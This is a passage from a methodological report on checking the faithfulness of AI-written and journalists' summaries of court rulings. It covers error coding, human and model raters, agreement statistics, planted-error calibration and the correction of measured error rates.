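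For dates, the rater checks when the document was written, what period the statement describes, and whether the document records a later change. In the 2024 test, Lexis+ AI presented a superseded rule as current. It relied on a California decision, *Arturo D.*, to explain when police may search a car for a driver's identity papers, and cited *People v. Lopez* in support, although *Lopez* had overturned *Arturo D.* A rater who read only the description of the old rule in *Lopez* might have approved the answer, but reading on to the outcome would have exposed the error.

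Another Lexis+ AI answer relied on a valid case that described *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, the abortion ruling that the Supreme Court overruled in 2022. Someone who checked only the cited case might not have noticed the problem. A study of research tools should count this error, because lawyers use those tools to find current law. A study of summaries should count it only if the documents chosen in advance for checking include the overruling decision, or if the summary presents the old standard as current when the source gives a date for it.

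### Checking the Harrow summary

The summary reads: "The court ruled that the Authority knew of the hazard and warned that the decision 'will bankrupt every transit system'." This sentence splits cleanly into two claims if the rater repeats "the court" as the subject of "warned".

| Step | Claim about the Authority's knowledge | Claim about the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Restore references | The appeals court ruled that the Authority knew of the platform hazard | The appeals court warned that its own decision "will bankrupt every transit system" |
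| Find the passage | "on the facts alleged, the Authority may have had notice" | The same words about bankruptcy |
| Who says it? | The majority, as the summary implies | One dissenting judge, not the court |
| With what force? | An assumption for deciding whether the suit could continue, not a finding | A prediction without legal force |
| Under what conditions? | Only if Harrow's allegations are true | None in the passage |
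| As of when? | Before any court had heard evidence | At the time of the ruling, about the future |

Restoring the references makes the claim about the warning look odd, since courts seldom predict that their own decisions will bankrupt anyone. This doesn't prove an error, but it is a good reason to check the passage for another speaker. The passage confirms the error, because the claim passes the test "according to the ruling" but fails "according to the majority". The rater therefore codes the claim as a wrong speaker.

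In the claim about knowledge, "on the facts alleged" is both a condition and a sign of status. Under the codebook, the rater records the missing phrase as a single error, wrong status, and leaves the lawyer to judge the change from "had notice" to "knew".

If the model had written that the court "warned of ruin for public transport", a search for those exact words would find nothing. The rater would search for "transit" instead, find the same dissent and record the same error.

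## Choosing, training and testing human raters

To trace "ruin for public transport" back to the *Harrow* dissent, a rater has to read the whole ruling and know that a dissenting judge does not speak for the court. Few studies have used raters with that knowledge. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Legal Summarization* (2025), only 20% of studies in the field included human evaluation, and 9% of those used legal experts.

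### Who can see which errors

The table compares five possible raters. "Court reporter" here means a journalist who covers the courts.

| Rater | Well placed to see | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| The document's author | Changes to the meaning of the author's own words | Ambiguities, because the author remembers the intended meaning |
| Lawyer in the field | Wrong status, lost conditions, misstated holdings | Gaps that the lawyer fills from memory |
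| Court reporter | Wrong names, roles and stages of a case; misleading emphasis | Narrow legal conditions |
| Law student | Altered quotations, wrong speakers, conditions stated in the text | Distinctions that lawyers learn in practice |
| Lay reader | What the summary leads an ordinary person to believe | Misstated holdings and most other legal errors |

Legal training matters most where everyday synonyms differ in law. *JUDGEBERT* (Beauchemin, Albert-Rochette and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from Quebec, where an "automobile" moves by mechanical force but a "vehicle" may also move by human force, so a bicycle is a vehicle but not an automobile. A lay reader would probably see nothing wrong with a summary that swapped the two words.

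Although lay readers can't tell that a summary misstates a holding, they can report what it led them to believe. The researcher could give one group the faulty *Harrow* summary and another the corrected one, then ask both whether a court has decided that the Authority knew of the hazard. Suppose 31 of 40 readers of the faulty version say yes, compared with 6 of 40 readers of the corrected one. The error then misled about 25 readers in 40, which is better evidence of its severity than a rater's guess about how readers would react.

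*From Benchmarking to Reasoning* (Le, 2026) also used lay readers, 253 in all, but only to rate readability. Five law students scored accuracy and marked errors of nine types. The outputs came from four models, all since superseded, which explained 60 articles of Vietnamese law in simple terms, with an example. Each model explained every article twice, which produced 480 outputs.

| Model | Readability (lay readers, 1–5) | Accuracy (law students, 1–5) | Errors marked (law students) |
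|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-1 | 4.93 | 4.39 | 89 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 4.78 | 4.71 | 196 |
| GPT-4o | 4.55 | 3.78 | 168 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 4.41 | 4.65 | 141 |

The students gave Claude the highest score for accuracy, although they found more errors in its explanations than in any other model's. The lay readers considered its explanations the second most readable. Le attributes the high accuracy score to Claude handling the simpler parts of each article well, though it often failed on the hardest parts. Clarity and the relevance of the example also made up 30% of the score. Raters should mark individual errors, because an overall score can hide them.

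For most studies, law students are a sensible choice for the first two ratings, with a lawyer to settle disputes and lay readers to test severity. Court reporters could replace the students when the summaries are for the general public, but not in a study that compares models with reporters, because they would be judging their own profession.

### Why raters miss errors in fluent text

*STORYSUMM* (Subbiah, Ladhak and colleagues, 2024) tested several groups of raters on 96 summaries that language models had written of short stories. Workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, judged 97% of the summaries faithful. Freelancers from the hiring site Upwork judged 64% faithful, and the researchers judged 45% faithful.

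Three Upwork freelancers then judged the summaries sentence by sentence. They agreed with one another almost perfectly, but found only 35 of the 60 faulty summaries that the researchers eventually identified by combining several methods. The errors that people missed tended to be small details or slight changes of meaning. In one story, a man turns down a woman's advances and his husband insults her, but the summary attributed both acts to the same man. This misattribution was found only when other freelancers checked a list of possible errors suggested by GPT-4. The suggestions helped them find 50 of the 60 faulty summaries, but also led them to reject about 15 sound ones.

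Fluent errors don't prompt a reader to check the source the way a clumsy sentence or an impossible date does. A rater finds them only by comparing every detail in the summary with the document, which someone reading for the gist won't do.

Experts also miss errors in fluent text. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarizes a simulation in which 20 physicians edited 18 AI-drafted replies to patients. Four drafts contained errors, and on average the physicians missed two thirds of them. Only one physician corrected all four, yet 90% of the physicians said the drafts were trustworthy. The physicians were trying to answer messages, so raters whose only job is to find errors should do better.

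Short training may not help much. For *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (2008), Schroter, Black and colleagues inserted nine major errors into each of three papers and sent them to 607 reviewers for the *BMJ*, a medical journal. The reviewers found an average of 2.58 errors in the first paper. Some then received training, but the averages for the next two papers were only 2.71 and 3.0. A Cochrane review of ten studies concluded that training may slightly improve reviewers' ability to detect errors. These reviewers were looking for flaws in research methods, which is harder to teach than comparing a claim with a passage.

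Practice is still worthwhile because it exposes unclear instructions. Beauchemin and colleagues had five law students try out their task on 15 examples and gave them feedback. The students had trouble with an eight-level simplicity scale, so the researchers reduced it to four levels. Before the 271 journalists in the broadcasters' study began, the EBU gave them written and video briefings with examples of minor and significant issues. A researcher studying legal summaries could brief raters in the same way, using the borderline cases in the codebook as examples.

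### Setting up the task

Raters should not know whether a person or a model wrote a summary. Harasta, Novotná and Savelka (2024), in *It Cannot Be Right If It Was Written by AI*, showed 75 lawyers and law students two short acknowledgements of debt, one labelled "AI-generated" and the other "human-crafted". People had written both, and the researchers swapped the labels for about half of the participants. On a five-point scale for correctness, the documents averaged 4.69 with the human label and 4.21 with the AI label. Lawyers may have become more used to AI since that survey in early 2024, but even a smaller bias could distort a comparison between models and reporters.

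A summary's style can reveal who or what wrote it even when the author's name is hidden, so the researcher should put all summaries in the same typeface and layout and remove links and opening phrases such as "Here is a summary". After the rating is done, the researcher can ask raters to guess who or what wrote each summary. If they are right much more often than they would be by chance, the blinding has failed, and the researcher should report that.

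Each rater should receive the rulings in a different random order, so that tiredness doesn't always affect the same ones. Raters can judge several summaries of one ruling in a row to avoid rereading it, but the order of the summaries should also vary from ruling to ruling.

Raters also need the whole document. The students in the Quebec study saw only isolated clauses from insurance contracts and had to imagine the rest.

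For every error, the rater should copy the passage that proves it. Otherwise, even experts may give reasons that nobody can check. *BriefMe* (2025), a set of test tasks for AI systems that help with legal briefs, quotes an expert rater who complained that a text "seems boring and very uninteresting". If a claim is unsupported, there is no passage to copy, so the rater should list the parts of the document they searched.

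"Don't know" should be a separate answer from "no error", because a forced guess looks like a real answer in the data. Each task should also show the date of the summary, so that raters know to disregard later events such as a reversal by a higher court.

### Estimating the time

In *STORYSUMM*, three of the researchers spent about ten hours judging 96 summaries and discussing their disagreements. If each of them spent the full ten hours, that is about six minutes per summary, for stories that averaged only 767 words. Beauchemin and colleagues allowed their law students up to five minutes to compare each legal text with its simplified version, and each student took up to 30 hours to finish 297 pairs.

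A summary of a long ruling will therefore take much more than six minutes to check. Reading 10,000 words at 250 words a minute takes 40 minutes. If the summary contains eight claims and each takes four minutes to check, that adds 32 minutes, for a total of 72. One rater would need 60 hours for 50 such summaries (400 claims), and having two raters check every summary would take 120 hours of combined time. A second summary of the same ruling adds about 32 minutes, because the rater has already read the document.

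Researchers often save time by having only one person rate most of the material. In *Aligning Language Models for Icelandic Legal Text Summarization* (2025), one attorney ranked summaries of 25 rulings, and two other experts ranked summaries for five of those rulings. For *Nyay-Darpan* (2025), a project on Indian consumer law, legal experts rated 150 summaries from each model in a single round, so the researchers could not calculate agreement. Having two people rate a random subset is a reasonable compromise. The subset should include summaries of all lengths, since raters may agree less about long ones.

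### Planting known errors

Agreement between raters doesn't show how many errors both missed, as the Upwork freelancers demonstrated. To estimate that number, the researcher can plant errors in faithful summaries and mix those summaries with the ones being studied. Someone who isn't a rater should make the changes, and the edited sentences should read as smoothly as the originals. The researcher may tell raters that the set contains planted errors, but not where they are. The researcher leaves the altered summaries out of the final error rate.

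Suppose a researcher plants 20 errors, and the whole procedure, including the lawyer's decisions, catches 14 of them:

| Planted error | Planted | Caught |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong speaker | 10 | 9 |
| Lost condition | 10 | 5 |
| Total | 20 | 14 |

The procedure catches 70% of the planted errors. In the earlier example of 400 claims, raters and the lawyer found 29 errors. If those were 70% of the real total, the summaries contained about 41 errors, and the error rate was 10.4% instead of 7.3%. Twenty planted errors are too few for a precise correction, since the 95% interval for the catch rate runs from 48% to 85%. The results by type still suggest that this study would undercount context collapse much more than misattribution.

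Raters can also mark sound claims as errors. To measure this, the researcher includes some claims that a lawyer has already confirmed as faithful. The corrected error rate is:

(observed rate − false alarm rate) / (catch rate − false alarm rate)

If raters mark 2% of sound claims as wrong, the estimated error rate is (7.25% − 2%) / (70% − 2%), or 7.7%. A false alarm rate of only 2% almost cancels out the effect of missing 30% of the errors, because there are so many more sound claims than wrong ones. Both corrections assume that the planted errors are about as hard to spot as the real ones. A crude planted error, such as crediting a ruling to the wrong country, would make the raters look better than they are.

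### Measuring agreement beyond chance

Suppose two raters check the same 100 claims. Both see an error in 10 claims, and neither sees one in 80. In five of the remaining 10, only the first rater sees an error, and in the other five, only the second does. They agree on 90% of the claims.

Much of that agreement could arise by chance. Each rater marks 15 claims as wrong and 85 as right. If they distributed those marks at random, they would both mark a given claim as wrong 0.15 × 0.15 of the time and both mark it as right 0.85 × 0.85 of the time. Chance agreement is therefore 0.0225 + 0.7225, or 0.745. Cohen's kappa shows how much of the remaining room for agreement the raters achieved:

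κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here, κ = (0.90 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745), or about 0.61. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The same 90% agreement can give very different values, depending on how common errors are:

| Both see an error | Neither does | They disagree (split evenly) | Agreement | Kappa |
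|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 45 | 10 | 90% | 0.80 |
| 10 | 80 | 10 | 90% | 0.61 |
| 2 | 88 | 10 | 90% | 0.23 |
| 0 | 90 | 10 | 90% | −0.05 |

In the bottom row, the raters never agree on an error, but the percentage alone would make them look reliable. *Summarisation of German Judgments in conjunction with a Class-based Evaluation* (2025) advises caution with agreement scores when one of two answers is rare. The researcher should publish the counts as well as kappa.

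Kappa also has a margin of uncertainty, with a rough 95% interval of 0.38 to 0.84 for the worked example. The margin can be even wider in small studies. *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law* (2025) reports a related coefficient of 0.61 for how fully summaries included the facts, with an interval from −0.22 to 0.90.

Cohen's kappa is designed for two raters who choose between categories. Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to larger groups, usually with the same number of raters for every item. Krippendorff's alpha is needed when the number of raters varies from claim to claim, when some answers are missing, or when the categories have an order. On the four-point severity scale, for example, alpha can count scores of 1 and 4 as a larger disagreement than scores of 3 and 4. Alpha equals 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance).

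### How well legal raters agree

In the Vietnamese study, two senior students independently marked errors in each of the 480 outputs and reached a kappa of 0.72. Le describes this as substantial agreement and as support for the clarity of the nine error categories. But the paper gives a single kappa for all nine, so the students may have agreed much better on invented facts than on oversimplification. Le also acknowledges that students may miss subtleties that practising lawyers would notice.

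The five law students in Quebec agreed far less when they scored, from 1 to 10, how well 297 simplified insurance texts preserved the legal meaning of the originals. Agreement was 26%, and Krippendorff's alpha was 0.10. The percentage exaggerates the problem if a 7 and an 8 count as disagreement, but the low alpha shows that the students' scores had little in common. Three students often gave perfect scores, while the other two were stricter and gave the lowest score more often.

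The raters had different tasks in the two studies, which probably explains part of the gap. The Vietnamese students looked for specific errors in explanations of a complete article of law, while the Quebec students judged legal meaning as a whole without seeing the rest of the contract. The Quebec students agreed more when they only had to identify the type of clause, with an alpha of 0.55.

Experienced lawyers disagree too. In the study of German judgments, legal experts differed on what counted as an error in legal reasoning. They also agreed little about legal language, even for eight summaries made up entirely of sentences from the judgments.

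### When disagreement is informative

Some disagreements are noise, such as when one rater overlooks a footnote or clicks the wrong button. Others persist because the raters interpret a passage differently. To tell which kind it is, the researcher can show each rater the passage that the other copied. If a rater then says "I missed that", the disagreement was an oversight. If both have read the passage and still disagree, the researcher can learn something about the document or the codebook from their disagreement.

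The three experts in *STORYSUMM* initially all agreed on only 46% of the summaries, but after discussion they agreed on every label they kept. This suggests that many of their disagreements were oversights, although the less confident experts may also have given way. The split between strict and lenient students in Quebec looks more like a difference in standards, because it recurred across many texts. Beauchemin and colleagues suggest that some students may have used their legal knowledge to infer the missing context.

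Breaking a text into small points seems to reduce disagreement about facts more than disagreement about judgment. In *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)* (2025), legal experts assessed answers to legal questions first as a whole and then point by point. The second method raised their agreement on correctness by 11%, but agreement on relevance stayed low. Raters in *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law* also had trouble agreeing on whether a summary favored one side, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.47 for criminal cases and 0.28 for private disputes.

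Researchers should therefore report objective errors, such as altered quotations and wrong speakers, separately from judgment errors, such as misleading emphasis. Tillinghast's work on disputes between sources and reporters also suggests this separation. Lost conditions need a figure in each group, with missing words counted as objective errors and losses that change the legal meaning counted as judgment errors. A single agreement coefficient for both groups could make the quotation checks look unreliable or hide disagreement about emphasis.

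### Adjudication and what it hides

Adjudication means settling disagreements between raters. For *Gavel* (2026), a study of long legal summaries, three people annotated each of the ten longest summaries and a fourth settled the differences. In the Vietnamese study, the students resolved every disagreement in a group session that the lead researcher moderated.

Le published only the error counts from after that session. The 480 outputs had 594 errors, including 85 omissions of exceptions or limitations, the type closest to context collapse. Readers can't tell how many of those 85 both students found independently, or whether some students changed their minds more often than others. The students may have deferred to the researcher, who had designed the study.

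Averaging scores can hide disagreement between raters. If three raters on the Quebec scale gave a text 9 and two gave it 1, the average would be 5.8. That falls in the range for "seems imprecise", even though three raters considered the text accurate and two considered it plainly wrong.

Adjudication also can't catch errors that every rater missed. After discussing their disagreements, the *STORYSUMM* experts had still found only 43 of the 60 faulty summaries.

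A researcher should save the raters' original marks before any discussion and publish them beside the final verdicts, with the passages and the reason for each change. In the example of 400 claims, the raters agreed that 20 were wrong and 350 were right, and disagreed about 30. If each rater marked half of those 30 wrong, kappa was 0.53. The error rate would be 5% if an error counted only when both raters marked it and 12.5% if one rater was enough, compared with 7.3% after the disagreements were settled.

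## Using language models as raters

At the pace estimated for human raters, two people would need a combined 2,400 hours to check summaries of 1,000 long rulings. Journalists in the BBC-EBU study reported that reviewing a single AI answer could take hours, partly because poor sourcing made the evidence hard to find. According to the study's report, a method that relies so heavily on human reviewers needs further development before it can become a regular benchmark.

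In *Incremental Summarization for Customer Support via Progressive Note-Taking and Agent Feedback* (2025), a rater built on GPT-4o checked summaries of 522 customer support cases about 15 times faster than human annotators. It also matched an expert auditor's verdicts better than the annotators did on almost every measure. But it only had to answer three yes-or-no questions per case, such as whether the summary covered the customer's problem, which is easier than checking a legal summary.

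### An automated procedure

A researcher can automate most of the check in four steps:

1. A model splits the summary into claims.
2. Software retrieves the passages of the source document closest to each claim.
3. A model gives a verdict on each claim and copies the passage that proves it.
4. People decide the uncertain cases.

Models split text into different numbers of claims, which changes the denominator of the error rate. In *A Red Teaming Framework for Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4o extracted an average of 22 claims per article and Gemma-27b extracted 14. Two errors would therefore give an error rate of 9% with GPT-4o's count and 14% with Gemma-27b's. The same model should split every summary in a study, and a person should check a sample to make sure that words such as "if" and "alleged" stay attached to their claims.

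Raters need the source document, but not all of it at once. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) varied what raters saw. With only the most relevant 11% of the source, a rater kept 98% of the recall (the share of real errors it finds) it had with the full source. Hiding the right source among ten irrelevant documents reduced recall by 2 to 5 points. In a test on news summaries, adding a correct reference summary beside the article removed 82% of the precision gained from the article. Giving the rater an official syllabus along with the ruling might cause the same problem.

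A model rating a summary of a legal document needs more than the passage closest to each claim. For the bankruptcy claim in the *Harrow* summary, the closest passage is the sentence in the dissent, and nothing in that sentence shows that it comes from a dissent. The software should therefore attach the opinion's heading and author to each passage, along with any definitions that apply.

The rater's instructions should ask whether a summary preserves the strength of a claim as well as its content. The rubric in *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) counts a summary as faithful only if the claim keeps its "original meaning and epistemic strength". It also includes a warning that the claim may be deliberately false, so that the rater doesn't mark a faithful summary of a false statement as an error. Asking the rater for evidence can also reduce false alarms. When Kumar and colleagues numbered the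 source sentences and required a citation for every complaint, false alarms fell from 3.36 to 2.88 per error-free answer.

A case is uncertain if the verdict changes between runs, if two models disagree, or if the copied passage is not in the document. People should also check a random sample of the confident verdicts, because these can be wrong too.

Researchers can test each step separately. For *Discharge Summary Generation Is Not Just Summarization* (2026), a study of hospital summaries, Claude Opus 4.6 rechecked 797 of an automated system's decisions on whether a patient's records supported a fact. Without seeing the system's answers, it agreed with 88% of them. Agreement between two models doesn't prove that either was right, but low agreement would have shown which step to repair.

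### What software can settle

Some checks need no language model at all, and others need a person even when a model has already given a verdict.

| Question | Who or what should decide | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Do the quoted words appear in the document? | Text search | Scanning errors hide a match |
| Does the passage that the model copied exist? | Text search | The passage is real but doesn't support the verdict |
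| Does a cited case exist? | Database lookup | The database lacks the case |
| Whose voice is it? | A model, with a person checking dissents and retold arguments | The speaker's name is pages away |
| How much force does the statement have? | A model, with a lawyer checking doubtful cases | The model treats "may have" and "had" as equivalent |
| Does a lost condition change the legal meaning? | A lawyer | Lawyers disagree |

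Models are least reliable as raters when they grade legal reasoning. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) tested models on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which hears disputes over public contracts. Another model then graded the answers, and its grades differed substantially from those of human examiners.

### Marking errors in hotel descriptions

*Real-World Summarization* (Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood, 2025) compared how well people and models mark the exact words that are wrong in hotel highlights, short advertising lines that a model had written from longer descriptions. Two of 124 crowd workers marked each of the 496 highlights. They labelled errors as incorrect, not checkable against the description, or misleading because the information was out of context.

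The table shows F1 scores for how much the marks overlapped. F1 combines recall with precision (the share of marks that match the other rater's) and is 1 if two sets of marks match completely. The table gives ranges because the researchers compared each model with both groups of people.

| Comparison | Longer descriptions: same words and error type | Longer: same words only | Shorter descriptions: same words and error type | Shorter: same words only |
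|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person and person | 0.20 | 0.34 | 0.11 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o and person | 0.08–0.09 | 0.19–0.26 | 0.10–0.15 | 0.27–0.29 |
| Gemma 3 and person | 0.04–0.07 | 0.16 | 0.07–0.09 | 0.20–0.22 |

The human raters hardly agreed with each other, so their marks are a poor standard for judging the models. Schmidtová and colleagues conclude that no model reached the human level of agreement, which holds for the longer descriptions. On the shorter ones, however, GPT-4o agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another, though it marked far more errors (298, compared with 144 and 161 for the two groups of people). Another model, o3-mini, marked very few errors, but those were real.

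Poor work by the crowd workers explains some of the disagreement. Only 24% passed both attention checks, and when experts reviewed 60 of the marked errors, they found that 32 were not errors. The models in this test are also out of date. The test's most useful lesson for legal summaries is that researchers should check their human raters before using them to grade a model.

### Detecting false legal citations

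In *Who Checks the Citations?*, researchers at Princeton tested models on a task closer to this one: picking out the faulty parts of short legal texts. They built a set of 1,300 texts called LePhantomCite. Of these, 1,000 were excerpts from US appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before lawyers could have used ChatGPT, and the researchers planted errors in half of them. The other 300 were models' statements of what a case had held, most of them false.

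The best system was an agent built on GPT-5, which could search a legal database and the web for up to 30 steps per excerpt. It found 82.8% of the errors, compared with 63.1% for GPT-5 without these tools. But its precision was only 47.6%, so more than half of its flags were false alarms. Precision would probably be lower in ordinary filings, where a smaller share of citations is wrong.

Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, give the agent's recall for each type of error:

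| Planted error | Share found |
|---|---|
| Case that does not exist | 100% |
| Case name that does not match the citation | 97.1% |
| Holding misrepresented | 84.0% |
| Quotation with a word or two changed | 82.6% |
| Wrong page number | 18.2% |

A database lookup can identify the two types that the agent found most easily, but identifying the other three requires the text of the opinion. The agent missed about one in six altered quotations, although a plain text search of the opinion would catch them all.

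Restricted access to case law caused many of the failures. Free databases usually lack the official page numbers, which come from commercial publishers, so the agent had little chance of catching a wrong page number. The test also included 129 correct citations that a lookup in CourtListener, a large free database, could not find. GPT-5 wrongly flagged 24% of them and Qwen3.5 flagged 66%, apparently because weaker models treat a missing record as proof that a citation is invented. PACER, the official federal system, charges by the page, and commercial services can bill up to $100 per query. Canada has a free national database, CanLII, but it does not allow automated agents.

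A study of summaries mostly avoids this problem because the researcher already has the ruling, but the problem still arises when a claim depends on another case or statute.

### Long documents and faulty records

Long documents remain difficult for model raters. In *Gavel*, GPT-5 scored 72.2 out of 100 when it extracted 26 kinds of information, such as parties and remedies, from experts' summaries of lawsuits. The best method for extracting the same information from the court documents used GPT-4.1 and scored 46.9.

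*Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (August 2026) tested how well models find errors in financial documents. F1 was 58 to 60% for short research reports, 39% for insurance contracts, 29% for legal documents and under 10% for bond prospectuses, which were among the longest. Regulatory documents were an exception at 50%, perhaps because the models had seen similar rules in training. The models had no separate source to check against, so these figures don't carry over directly to summaries. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) provides tests designed for raters, but the texts they judge average more than 9,000 tokens. Legal summaries are usually short, and they are difficult to rate because their sources are long.

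Extra information can also make a rater worse. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) asked models whether an answer relied on an internet technical standard that a newer one had replaced. The models saw the dates and abstracts of both standards. In some runs, they also saw a line from an official-looking record that wrongly listed the old standard as in force because the researchers had deleted the entry for its replacement. The table shows how many of 24 outdated citations each model caught.

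| Rater | With the two texts only | With the faulty record added |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 |

Warning the raters that the record was incomplete led every model except Gemma to catch most of the errors it had started missing, but it also brought back false alarms about standards that were still valid. Similarly, if a researcher attached a label such as "final rule" from an outdated agency list, a rater might trust the label even when the document itself reads "proposed".

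### Correcting the measured rate

The error rate that a model rater reports includes false alarms and leaves out the errors it missed. To correct it, people label a sample of claims that the model has also rated. The researcher uses the sample to calculate the model's sensitivity, the share of wrong claims it flags, and its specificity, the share of sound claims it leaves alone. The measured rate is made up of both kinds of flag:

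measured rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (measured rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

This is the same correction used for human raters, with the false alarm rate written as 1 − specificity. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces the correction to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen.

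Suppose a model with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95 flags 120 of 1,000 claims, a measured rate of 12%. The estimated true error rate is (0.12 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1), or 0.07 / 0.75, which is about 9.3%. Of the roughly 93 wrong claims, the model flagged about 75 and missed about 18. Its other 45 or so flags were false alarms.

The human-labelled sample adds its own uncertainty. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives an interval that includes it. If people had labelled 440 other claims and found 40 wrong and 400 sound, the 95% interval would run from 5.5% to 13.8%. An interval around the uncorrected 12% would be half as wide, from 10.1% to 14.2%, but centred on a biased estimate.

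The correction fails when the rater is poor or the sample is small. If the model had flagged only 4% of the claims, the formula would give −1.3%, which is impossible. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), three of four corrected rates for a film catalogue were negative because the estimate of specificity rested on three labels. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the result also becomes unstable as the sum of sensitivity and specificity approaches 1, where the rater does no better than guessing. No formula can recover a rate from a rater that never flags anything, as in *Catching One in Five* (2026), where an automated rater reported no defects in an AI agent's conversations although people had confirmed 23.

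The labelled sample must come from the same kind of document as the rest of the study, because a rater's sensitivity and specificity vary with the material. Suppose the sensitivity of 0.80 and specificity of 0.95 came from summaries of short press releases, but the true values for long rulings were 0.50 and 0.90. A measured error rate of 12% would then mean a true rate of 5%, not 9.3%. The sample may contain a larger share of errors than the study does, provided that the rater's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both.

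A labelled sample used to correct for a model's rating errors should include every kind of item the model rates, but even careful studies can miss this requirement. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used such a correction to estimate how often reviews of scientific papers raised similar points. Its labelled sample contained no pairs of human reviews, so the researchers had to assume that the model's error rates were the same for those pairs as for the labelled ones. Likewise, a sample of only AI summaries can't show how well a model checks reporters' accounts.

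### Leniency and shared blind spots

Shah and colleagues list three biases that earlier research had found in model raters, which can favor an answer for its position, for its length, or because they wrote it. Position matters little when a rater judges one claim at a time, but leniency towards its own output could change a comparison between summarizers. Suppose a rater flags 12% of claims from each of two summarizers, one of which is the same model as the rater. If its specificity is 0.95 for both, but its sensitivity is 0.80 for the other model's summaries and 0.60 for its own, the true error rates are 9.3% for the other model and 12.7% for its own. The researcher should measure sensitivity separately for each summarizer.

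Language models used as raters don't always prefer machine-written text. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026), five models rated summaries written by people and by the same five models. After steps to reduce bias, all five rated the human summaries higher for faithfulness and informativeness. A model might still favor its own summaries over those of other models.

A more serious objection is that the rater and the summarizer may miss the same things. If both models overlook the heading of a dissent, the rater will approve the summarizer's resulting errors. Adding more raters may not help. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), a specialized rating model made 84 errors with high confidence, and the median verdict of three general language models gave the same wrong answer in 73 of those cases.

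One way to check for rater bias is to repeat the rating with a model from another company. *On Improving Faithfulness of Podcasts from Documents* (2026) did this with material that included legal and policy documents, replacing GPT-4o with Qwen2.5-72B. The scores changed slightly, and the ranking of the systems stayed broadly the same. This check can reveal a bias specific to one rater, but it can't reveal kinds of error that both raters miss, because their ratings would still agree.

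Human labels give a better answer. If people find errors that both models overlook, the rater's measured sensitivity falls and the correction raises the estimated error rate. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* defends its own model rater partly on this ground. However, its labelling form displayed the model's verdict, which may have influenced the people checking it. Researchers should hide the verdict until the person has finished labelling.

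Human labels can't reveal errors that people also miss, although planted errors help to estimate how many there are. The correction also fixes only the overall rate. In the example of 1,000 claims, it shows that the rater missed about 18 errors but doesn't identify which claims contain them, so it doesn't protect a lawyer who relies on one of those summaries.

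## Comparing model summaries with reporters' accounts

A lawyer who distrusts a model's summary of a ruling could read a newspaper's account instead, but reporters misread rulings too. Two well-known figures seem to show which is riskier. People named in US newspaper stories found errors in 61% of them, while broadcasters' journalists found significant issues in 45% of AI assistants' answers. But the two studies differed in nearly everything that affects an error rate:

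| | Newspaper survey | Study of AI answers |
|---|---|---|
| Rater | A person named in the story | A journalist from a participating broadcaster |
| Unit | A local news story | An answer to a question |
| Threshold | Any error, however small | A significant issue |
| Task | Finding out what happened and reporting it | Answering from material that others had published |
| Period | 2002–2003 | 2025 |

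If minor issues count, as they did in the newspaper survey, the assistants' rate rises from 45% to 81%, which moves it from below the newspapers' rate to above it. Nobody can calculate the newspapers' rate for serious errors alone, because the average severity of each type of error doesn't show how many stories contained a serious one.

### The order of error types

The ranking of error types by frequency is safer to compare than the error rates, because it depends less on how strict the raters were. Swiss sources found more errors than American sources did, but the types ranked in almost the same order. In the US newspapers, missing information was the most common error, followed by distorted quotations and misquotes. The assistants' answers had problems with sourcing most often, followed by accuracy and context.

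The ranking still depends on the list of categories. Sourcing could not rank first in the newspaper survey because the questionnaire had no such category. Splitting a category also moves both parts down the ranking. Maier counted misquotes and distorted quotations separately, but together they might have ranked above missing information.

Applying one codebook to both kinds of text avoids these problems. If lost conditions are the most common error in model summaries and wrong names are the most common in reporters' accounts, an editor knows what to check first in each. But ranking error types by frequency doesn't show who makes more errors, since a writer with 3 errors and a writer with 300 could have the same ranking.

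### How reporters misread rulings

On 28 June 2012 the US Supreme Court ruled on the Affordable Care Act, whose "individual mandate" required people to have health insurance. The government had argued that Congress could impose the mandate under its power to regulate commerce or its power to tax. The Court rejected the first argument and accepted the second, so the mandate survived, but CNN and Fox News both reported that the Court had struck it down.

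SCOTUSblog's *We're getting wildly differing assessments* reconstructs the next few minutes from interviews with the people involved. Producers for both networks started with the syllabus, the summary at the front of the decision, and read near the bottom of its second page that the mandate was not valid under the Commerce Clause. CNN's producer told his control room that it "looks like" the Court had struck down the mandate. Seconds later he reached the tax argument on the third page and said "Wait, wait", but the network was already publishing the news.

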